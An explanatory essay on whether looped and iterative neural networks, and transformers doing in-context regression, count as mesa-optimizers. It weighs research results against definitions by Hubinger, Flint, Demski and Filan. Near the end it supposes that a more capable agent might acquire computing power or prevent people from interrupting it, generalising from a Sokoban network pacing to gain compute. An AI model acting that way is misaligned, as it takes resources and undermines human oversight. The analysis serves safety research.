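For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with w starting at 0 and η = 0.1, the first errors are 2 and 4. The sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so w rises to 1. The errors are now 1 and 2, the sum is 5, and w rises to 1.5. The next step raises w to 1.75. Each step halves the distance between w and its correct value, 2.

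von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show that a single attention layer can carry out such a step. An attention layer compares a query from one position with a key from each other position and uses the matches to weight the values it adds up. Standard attention passes the matches through a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Linear attention omits the softmax, so each weight is just the product of key and query.

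Let each example's key be xᵢ and its value 0.1 times yᵢ, and let the query be the new input x. The layer then computes

0.1 · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂) · x

For x = 3, this is 0.1 × 10 × 3 = 3, the prediction for w = 1. The layer does the same at the positions of the examples and subtracts the results from their targets, so 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. These are the errors that the next gradient step needs, so the same layer can simply run again:

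| Passes | w | Remaining targets | Prediction for x = 3 | L(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 4.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25, 0.5 | 5.25 | 0.156 |

The network stores the remaining targets and the negated prediction. It never stores w or computes L(w). The squared error is present only through its gradient, which the layer's weights produce.

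### Do trained transformers find this solution?

The construction shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. Its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, they could even average the trained weights with the constructed ones without raising the error. Training had applied the layer only once, but when the researchers applied it repeatedly, its error fell just as it does in gradient descent. (They had to damp the updates of both to keep them stable.)

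A layer trained to run twice did better than two ordinary gradient steps. It matched a variant of gradient descent that also rescales the inputs between steps, so that a single step size works better in every direction.

These networks were trained specifically for regression. The next paper, by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trains transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do. Each element s is a list of numbers, and the next is a matrix times the current one plus some noise. Every sequence has a new random matrix, so memorizing one would not help. The researchers propose that the network fits its own matrix Φ to the sequence so far by reducing

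L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(t+1) − Φ·s(t)‖²

They call this process mesa-optimization and L the mesa-objective, following Hubinger and colleagues.

The evidence is strongest for a single linear attention layer, which learned almost exactly the weights for one gradient step. With six layers, the weights were so regular that the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 numbers and still reproduce the network's performance.

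They also compared the six-layer network with a hand-built algorithm that uses its early steps to rescale the inputs so that a single gradient step can come close to the best possible Φ. The algorithm's prediction error closely matched the network's at every sequence length. The match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not to imitate the network.

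Linear probes provided a further test. If the network improves its model step by step, probes should decode both the next element and the rescaled inputs more accurately from deeper layers. They did, and their accuracy also rose as the sequence got longer.

The researchers also designed a "mesa-layer" that finds the best Φ in one step, with a small penalty on large values. A network with one standard attention layer followed by a mesa-layer predicted better than a standard transformer with seven attention layers, as you would expect if the seven layers approximate the same calculation.

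### What happens with more loops

A transformer with separate layers can take only as many gradient steps as its depth allows, but a looped one could take more by repeating its layers. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* that, for a simplified looped transformer, the parameters with the lowest training loss carry out one gradient step per loop, rescaling the gradient to suit the typical spread of the inputs.

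The theorem assumes linear attention, noise-free data from a normal distribution and parameter matrices with many entries fixed at zero. It also requires a very large number of examples in a single prompt, more than a million when each input has two numbers and the model loops twice. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the theorem's guaranteed error is no better than a single gradient step can achieve. The paper proves a stronger result, in which the number of loops needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of dimensions.

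In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a more realistic model, a single standard transformer layer with softmax. With 20 loops, it matched a 12-layer transformer on regression with one twelfth of the parameters and came close to the exact solution.

If the researchers trained the model with enough loops and added the input at every loop, the error stayed low when the model ran for more loops than in training. With too few training loops, the error could grow after the last trained loop, and without the repeated input it grew quickly.

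Even the stable models settled before the last trained loop, with a small error that more loops did not remove. Gradient descent in the worked example, by contrast, would keep halving its distance from the answer. In one variant of the task, with 40 examples, the looped model's error was 0.0006, while an exact method's was below 10⁻¹². Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that the model imitates an iterative algorithm only on data like its training data.

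They also found that the looped model did worse than the 12-layer transformer when they tripled the inputs. Gradient descent can fail in the same way, so this result alone doesn't rule it out. Tripling the numbers in the worked example gives the pairs (3, 6) and (6, 12), and with a step size of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 9 and then to −22.5. A network that has learned a step size for one range of inputs would have the same problem. The looped model differs more clearly from gradient descent in the error that remains on familiar data.

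### Criticisms and replies

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that this research relies on linear attention, which practical transformers do not use. It also criticizes the focus on linear regression and the assumption that each token already contains both x and y.

The sequence experiments address part of this criticism. Von Oswald and colleagues repeated them with standard seven-layer transformers, which use softmax and receive one element per token. The first layer learned to copy the previous element into the current token, which creates the required pairs. Replacing any one of the later attention layers with a linear version hardly changed the error, provided the elements had enough dimensions. The results also held for some nonlinear sequences, for which early layers transformed the data so that a linear model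 could fit it.

The evidence is less direct for these larger networks. The researchers could compare the one-layer network's weights with a known solution, but for seven layers they rely mainly on probe results and similar error curves. They also test whether the network instead finds the most similar earlier element and copies what came after it. That method gets much worse as the elements get longer, while fitting a matrix does not, which counts against copying. However, a method other than gradient descent for finding the best Φ might produce the same probe results and error curves.

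The training data are a more serious limitation. Every sequence follows a rule that the network can recover by minimizing squared error, so the task strongly favours this objective. Ordinary text has no such simple rule. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that mesa-optimization still needs study outside their controlled setting, and they expected the findings of the 2022 paper to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. In defence of the work's relevance, they point out that their networks reproduce some behaviours of large language models, including a brief rise in error after the first few examples.

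They attribute this rise to how the network pairs its inputs. Given a regression problem as the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the sequence-trained network paired each element with the next, forming the correct pair (x₁, y₁) but also the meaningless pair (y₁, x₂). A conventional program that fits the same pairs shows the same early rise in error. This suggests that the network and the program use the same method, as a shared mistake also suggested for the maze network and dead-end filling.

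The mistake is also a small example of a mesa-objective that fails on a new task. Fitting every consecutive pair is right for the training sequences, where each element determines the next, apart from noise. In the regression problem, this objective makes the network fit a relationship between y₁ and x₂ that does not exist.

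## Is iterating until done a form of inner optimization?

A transformer that fits a model to the examples in its input performs an optimization it learned in training. The rule s ← 3 also iterates until it is done, but few people would call it an optimizer. The table compares the main cases so far on five questions.

| Case | Does the state settle? | Does the start matter? | Does it compare alternatives? | Can researchers locate an objective? | Does altering the objective change behaviour? |
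|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | Yes | Only its sign | No | Not inside the rule | Nothing to alter |
| 2022 maze network | Usually into a two-point cycle, with a steady answer | Not in the tests so far | No sign of it | None found | Not testable yet |
| HRM, TRM and EqR | Often, but slowly and sometimes on a wrong answer | On some puzzles | Not within a run | None found | Not testable yet |
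| InfiLoop | Correct answers stay in place | Not reported | It weighs each new state against earlier ones | A learned score that is higher for correct grids | Removing the score costs 6 to 7 points |
| Huginn | For almost all tokens | Hardly | No sign of it | None found | Not testable yet |
| Sokoban network | The plan does, until a move changes the picture | A bad plan usually gives way to a better one | Yes, competing routes | Disputed | Changing the values of a route changes the plan |
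| Energy-based networks | Usually | Sometimes | Between runs | Yes, the energy | Adding energies together poses a new problem |
| In-context fitting | Yes, if the steps are small enough | The fit always starts from zero | No, it improves a single fit | Squared error, through its gradient | New examples change both |

Whether a system settles doesn't reliably predict its entries in the other columns. The square-root rule settles without comparing anything, and the maze network gives correct answers even while its state cycles. An entry of "None found" also doesn't establish that there is none. The maze network's entry is based on its outputs and mistakes, whereas researchers studied the Sokoban network's weights channel by channel.

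Inner optimization doesn't require iteration, either. The mesa-layer described in the previous section finds the best fit in one step. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influences behaviour in a feed-forward network, which has no loop.

### Verdicts under the 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it has an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. There is no evidence of either in the maze network, in Huginn or in a single run of HRM, TRM or EqR. Running EqR from 128 starting points and keeping the run with the smallest residual is a search, but the researchers wrote both the search and its criterion.

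InfiLoop comes closer to inner optimization. Each update proposes a new state, and a learned score determines how much of the old state the proposal replaces. This resembles hill climbing, a simple search that proposes a change and keeps it if the result is better. But InfiLoop never rejects a proposal completely, and the scoring step was built into its architecture, so training determined only what the score measures.

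Energy-based networks search for low-energy answers because their designers programmed them to. Only the objective comes from training, so an energy-based network is not a full mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar case, TreeQN, a game-playing agent with a built-in tree search, and call it an optimizer by design. They suggest that training could produce an algorithm like TreeQN's in a sufficiently flexible network.

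In-context fitting is the strongest candidate for inner optimization, since training produced both the procedure and the objective. An ordinary training program can run gradient descent without computing the value of the loss, and it still optimizes. So the network can count as an optimizer even though it contains only the gradient of the squared error and not the error itself.

The Sokoban network is harder to classify, and its researchers have not been consistent. Taufeeque and colleagues called it a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box* in 2024, but their longer paper that year concluded that it probably does not search. These statements conflict under the 2019 definition, which requires a mesa-optimizer to search. Their later work found competing partial plans, which supports the mesa-optimizer label, but the abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* uses the more cautious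 phrase "planning-like algorithm".

Showing that iterating until done is not a form of inner optimization wouldn't settle whether these networks are safe. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

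### Optimization without search

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves from any state in a large set towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so after a disturbance. The definition requires neither search nor a stored objective. One example is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (s² − 2)². If you overwrite the current guess while the program is running, it still ends at √2. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree are also optimizing systems. Colliding billiard balls are not, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water is not one either, because the water stays in the set of positions where it began.

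Path independence is close to this definition applied to a latent state. The maze network with recall meets it, because it recovered after researchers erased its state, but the networks without recall don't. The rule s ← 3 also meets it, because it sends every number to 3. Flint can accept this because optimization in this account is a matter of degree, and a system that withstands more kinds of disturbance optimizes more strongly.

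The constructed network that fits y = wx by gradient steps fails Flint's test. It stores a running prediction and the part of each target that it has not yet explained. In the earlier example, the prediction after one pass is 3 and the correct answer is 6. If you then reset the stored prediction to 0, the remaining passes add only the missing 3, so the network ends at 3 instead of 6. It cannot recover because it has overwritten the original targets. A looped version that receives the input again at every loop might recover.

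In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that the 2019 paper's definition covers selection processes but leaves out control processes, including some powerful systems. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice is judged. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile's guidance system, follows a single path on which every step counts. A plant achieves complicated things with no apparent target stored anywhere, and a missile might use a model of the world without searching.

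The maze network mostly resembles a controller, because it keeps correcting one answer instead of trying several. Yet its intermediate answers have no consequences, which is typical of selection. Demski expects such mixed cases and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. The Sokoban network controls a game in which one bad push can be irreversible, but it also has something like selection inside, where routes compete.

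| Case | 2019 definition | Flint | Demski |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ← 3 | No | Yes, weakly | Control at most |
| Maze network with recall | No evidence | Yes | Mostly control |
| Maze network without recall | No evidence | No | Mostly control |
| Sokoban network | In part | Yes, together with the level | Control, with some selection inside |
| Energy-based networks | Yes, by design | Yes | Selection |
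| In-context fitting, as constructed | Yes, if a gradient is enough | No | Selection |

(Demski counts gradient descent as selection, which decides the last two rows.)

Whether a model counts as an optimizing system can also change during training, even while its answers stay the same. Flint does not count a feed-forward network that recognizes faces as an optimizing system. Attractor Models become more like such a network as they train, because, as *Solve the Loop* describes, training shifts work from the iterative solver to the network that makes the first guess. In the terms of Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, this is a shift from direct optimization, which looks for the best answer while the system runs, towards amortised optimization, which evaluates a fixed function learned beforehand. The post treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

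### Necessary parts are not always optimizers

The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits Demski with the idea. Filan argues against defining an optimizer as anything whose presence makes some quantity much higher than it would otherwise be. That definition would wrongly include a bottle cap, because water stays in a bottle much longer with a cap on. It would also wrongly count a liver as an optimizer of its owner's bank balance, because a person without a liver could not earn money.

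Removing the contents of the Sokoban network's path channels makes it perform much worse. This shows that the network needs those contents, but not that they hold a plan, just as a worker needs a liver even though the liver doesn't plan the work. The evidence that the channels hold a plan comes from reading and editing their contents.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds that some optimizers fail the same test. If a backup program would solve any puzzle that a network left unsolved, removing the network would not change the number of solved puzzles, whatever the network does internally.

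Filan wants a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that people could recognize an optimizer without running it. In a later review of the essay, Filan still did not know of one. The essay does hint at one when it says that gradient ascent counts as optimization because each iteration improves its objective a little. To apply this hint to a trained network, you first have to know the network's objective.

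### The training loss and the residual as objectives

The network can't compute its training loss at run time, because doing so requires the correct answer. As Hubinger and colleagues note, a trained system's output no longer depends directly on the base objective. At most, the network could be minimizing a substitute for the loss. *Equilibrium Reasoners* proposes something like this, arguing that training shapes the attractors so that settling into one also solves the puzzle.

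Overthinking makes answers worse as iterations are added, which would not happen if each iteration were a step down the training loss. Early iterations may not move steadily towards the answer either. *Equilibrium Reasoners* tested which rounds' errors to use when training updates the parameters only after all 16 rounds. Using every round gave the 47.1% accuracy on Sudoku mentioned earlier, while using only the last round gave 51.8% and using rounds 12 to 16 gave 57.5%. The paper suggests that early states are still in transition, so forcing them to match the answer gives misleading gradients. Because these results compare training methods, they are only indirect evidence about what a trained network does.

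The residual can be computed without knowing the answer, but it makes a poor training objective. The identity map, s ← s, has zero residual everywhere and solves nothing, because it returns whatever state it was given. *Equilibrium Reasoners* instead describes an ideal version of training as minimizing the loss subject to zero residual. The residual limits which states count as finished, and the loss determines what answers those states should give.

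At run time, ordinary iteration applies f and keeps the result, whether or not this reduces the residual. A program chooses the run with the smallest residual afterwards, in a separate step. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about earlier looped reasoners, where any evaluation of the state is used to stop a run or select an answer, not to guide the updates.

### A falling quantity is easy to find

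A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls at every iteration until a process settles. If the update is a contraction, the distance to the fixed point and the residual are both Lyapunov functions. For any process that finishes after a finite number of iterations, an even easier choice is the number of iterations left. It falls by one each time, but you have to run the process to find out what it is, so it explains nothing. Hubinger and colleagues give a similarly empty objective for a bottle cap, which scores 1 for doing whatever the cap does and 0 otherwise.

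A limit cycle complicates this slightly, because a function of the state returns to its old value whenever the state does, so it can't keep falling around the cycle. For the maze network, a Lyapunov function would have to stay constant once the state reached the cycle.

The update rule can also change during a run. In *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026), the network solves a series of problems that each require removing noise from an answer, and the update depends on the current stage. The paper notes that the network's fixed points describe what would happen if the stage were held constant. A quantity that falls at one stage might therefore rise at the next.

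A stricter requirement is that each update be a gradient step on some function V:

s ← s − ∇V(s)

In one dimension, every continuous update meets this requirement. You only need a V whose slope at s is s − f(s), and integrating s − f(s) always gives one. For the square-root rule on positive numbers, the result is

V(s) = s²/4 − (a/2) ln s

This has its minimum at √a, as an objective for finding square roots should. But the rule averages two numbers without computing V, and it doesn't reliably lower V. With a = 10,000, the first update from 1 overshoots the minimum so far that V rises from 0.25 to about 6.2 million. Another rule, s ← −s, is a gradient step on s² but never makes any progress, because it only flips the sign of s.

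### Turning while shrinking

In two dimensions, some convergent updates are not gradient steps on any function. Take a rule that shrinks the state by a factor of 0.9 and turns it by 90 degrees:

(a, b) ← (−0.9b, 0.9a)

From (1, 0), the state goes to (0, 0.9), then (−0.81, 0), then (0, −0.729). Its length falls by 10% each time, so the length is a Lyapunov function, and the state converges to (0, 0).

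This update cannot be a gradient step. At every point on a circle centred on (0, 0), it points partly inwards and partly anticlockwise along the circle. If it always pointed in the direction of steepest descent on some surface, walking anticlockwise around the circle would take you downhill all the way, and you would arrive back at your starting point lower than you left it, which is impossible.

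The same fact shows up in the Jacobian. For a gradient step, the Jacobian has to be symmetric, because the order in which you take second derivatives of V makes no difference. Here the Jacobian is

J = [0, −0.9; 0.9, 0]

with a semicolon between the rows. The two off-diagonal entries have opposite signs, so it is not symmetric.

You could loosen the requirement by letting a matrix multiply the gradient before each step. With V equal to half the squared length, the matrix [1, 0.9; −0.9, 1] reproduces this rule exactly, but the turning then comes from the matrix, and V accounts only for the shrinking.

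Trained networks can behave this way. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* argues that convergence to an attractor does not capture everything a looped network's state can do, and it found that HRM's state spirals near a solution. A symmetric Jacobian can stretch, shrink or flip a small disturbance, but it cannot make the disturbance spiral. Near those solutions, then, HRM's updates are not plain gradient steps on a function of its state. FPRM's state flips back and forth, which a gradient step can also do when it overshoots. (Gradient descent with momentum can spiral too, so HRM might still be following an objective less directly.)

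Researchers could test a network for this without knowing its objective. They would pick two random directions, u and v, and compare u·(Jv) with v·(Ju), which are always equal for a gradient step. In the turning example, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the two values are −0.9 and 0.9.

Experiments also suggest that requiring each update to be a gradient step is a real restriction. As the previous section described, replacing energy descent with a freely learned update cut the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' network on Sudoku-Extreme from 99.79% to 76.59%, even with five runs per puzzle. If the two kinds of update were interchangeable, the change should have mattered much less. But it may also have made training harder, so we can't tell how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the form of the update itself.

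### When an objective explains something

It is easy to find some function that a process lowers, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence of optimization. A useful objective should be simpler than the update it explains and should predict what the network does in new situations, including its mistakes. The best evidence comes from finding the objective inside the network and changing it.

The squared error proposed for in-context fitting does well on the first two criteria because it is simple and accounts for the network mistakenly fitting meaningless pairs in regression problems.

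The score for dead-end filling, which counted squares and pairs of neighbours, is less useful because it describes the procedure correctly but adds nothing to it. It correctly predicts that loops will stay in the maze, since removing a square from a loop would raise the score, but the simpler rule "remove every square with one open neighbour" makes the same prediction.

An objective can also fit the network's behaviour without being the one the network uses. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective inferred from behaviour the behavioural objective, and distinguish it from the mesa-objective, which the system uses to compute its behaviour. The mesa-objective is therefore the better guide to what the system will do in unfamiliar situations.

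### Finding a path and covering the targets

For mazes, the goal might be to find the shortest path, or just any path. The 2022 network leaves whole loops in its answer, so neither goal fits its behavior well.

A different network fits "find any path" better, at least in one case. Knutson and colleagues trained a simpler equilibrium model, and on a maze with loops it marked a valid path of length 11 when the shortest path had length 8. A single maze is very little evidence, and the researchers could not match this model to a known algorithm. They suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data.

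In Sokoban, the goal would be to get the boxes onto the targets, but the kernels that extend routes could produce the same behaviour without a separate goal.

Flint's idea of retargetability suggests a better test. A system is retargetable if a tiny change makes it pursue a different goal just as robustly. For example, a small change to the code of a robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley might make it move the ball to the top. For Sokoban, researchers could look for a small change to the weights that makes the network take boxes off the targets as skilfully as it now puts them on. The interventions described earlier sent boxes along different routes, which changes the network's behaviour less than giving it a new goal would.

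Retargetability alone is not enough either. If you change the 3 in s ← 3 to a 4, the rule reliably goes to 4, but this shows little because the rule faces no obstacles. The test is informative only if the altered network can still deal with walls, blocked routes and other difficulties.

### Weighing accuracy against computing cost

Perhaps these networks optimize for accuracy but trade it off against using more computation. The Sokoban network's pacing looks like an example, since it gives up some reward for more time to compute.

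The experiments with different penalties for standing still show that the penalty affected what the network learned, but not that the network takes it into account while playing. The penalty for a move is part of the training reward and does not appear in the image the network receives. If researchers changed the penalty after training, the network would keep pacing. A fixed habit such as "keep moving until the plan is complete" could produce the same behaviour. To show that the network takes the penalty into account, researchers would have to find an internal estimate of how much another iteration would help.

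EqR's learned stopping rule also doesn't compare the benefit of another round with the computation it would take. It is trained to predict whether the current answer is correct, and the designers decide how confident that prediction must be before the network stops.

Training can also favour fast algorithms without giving the network any measure of speed or requiring it to calculate how much compute an iteration takes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* argues that the maze network should learn an algorithm that needs as few iterations as possible, because training can require the answer at any iteration.

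### Goals inside and outside the computation

The residual, the energy and the squared error all concern numbers inside a computation. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about objectives and search procedures that generalize to the real world. The Sokoban network's path values are somewhere in between, because they refer to where boxes will go in a game outside the network but don't estimate how much reward a plan will earn.

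A reply to Demski's essay points out that a system can search for plans that succeed in its model of the world and still achieve nothing if that model is wrong. A thermostat, by contrast, changes a room's temperature without searching.

There is a reasonable case for expecting a network that seeks internal consistency to develop outside goals. A network that acts can affect its own future inputs, so it has two ways to make its state and its input agree. It can change the state, or it can change the world. Suppose a controller keeps an estimate s of the temperature x in a room and also runs a heater:

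s ← (s + x)/2

x ← x + (20 − s)/4

Without the heater, the estimate settles at whatever the room's temperature is, but the whole system with the heater settles only when the room is at 20 degrees. Its fixed point therefore includes the temperature of the room itself, as well as the estimate.

Pacing gives this argument some support, since the trained Sokoban network acts in the game to get more time to compute. A more capable agent might do something similar on a larger scale, such as acquiring more computing power or preventing people from interrupting it. It could do this for any final goal that more computation would help it reach.

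The same heater example also supports the case against calling this inner optimization. The 20-degree target comes from the heater's rule, not from the rule that makes the estimate consistent. If the heater's rule contained 15 instead, the system would be equally consistent at 15 degrees. Something other than the consistency rule has to supply the outside goal, and in a trained network that would be training.

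Consistency is also easy to achieve internally, as the identity map and s ← 3 show. A network optimizing only for consistency would not need to do anything as difficult as changing the world, and would have nothing left to do once its state settled. Pacing fits this view too. The network paces because training rewarded it for an external goal, finishing levels, and the extra computation helps it finish them.

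The case against calling this inner optimization seems stronger for the networks studied so far. None of them shows a drive for internal consistency turning into a goal about the outside world. But pacing shows that unfinished computation can affect a network's actions once training rewards outside results.

### How supervised, predictive and reinforcement training differ

The maze and puzzle networks were trained by supervised learning, which compares each output with a correct answer. The output has no effect on the next problem, so training never rewards a network for influencing later problems. A network could still learn a wrong rule, as the maze network did, but a plan to change its surroundings would not improve its results in training.

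Predictive training also uses data that the network cannot change. When a language model predicts the next word of an existing text, its prediction doesn't affect how the text continues. The inner objectives researchers have found in this setting, such as squared error in small transformers, are about fitting the data. When people use the model to write, however, its output becomes part of its next input, so it can influence what follows, even though predictive training never rewarded it for doing so.

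Reinforcement learning does reward this kind of influence. In Sokoban, each move changes the next picture and the reward depends on where the boxes end up, so training strengthens whatever computations get the boxes to rewarded positions. The same applies to a language model rewarded for successful answers, because each token it writes affects the rest of the solution. Many language models are trained first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning, so a looped model could learn to refine its latent state in the first stage and to steer towards results in the second.

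Even then, the network need not contain an explicit goal. Demski warns that a system could act as a controller that powerfully optimizes for something without any internal search. Such a system could be badly misaligned without planning to deceive anyone, though Demski adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

An experiment on Sokoban could separate some of these effects. Researchers could train the same network to imitate a solver that wastes no moves, then compare it with the network trained by reinforcement learning. If the imitating network still formed plans but didn't pace, that would suggest that either kind of training can produce planning, while pacing to gain time depends on rewards for results.
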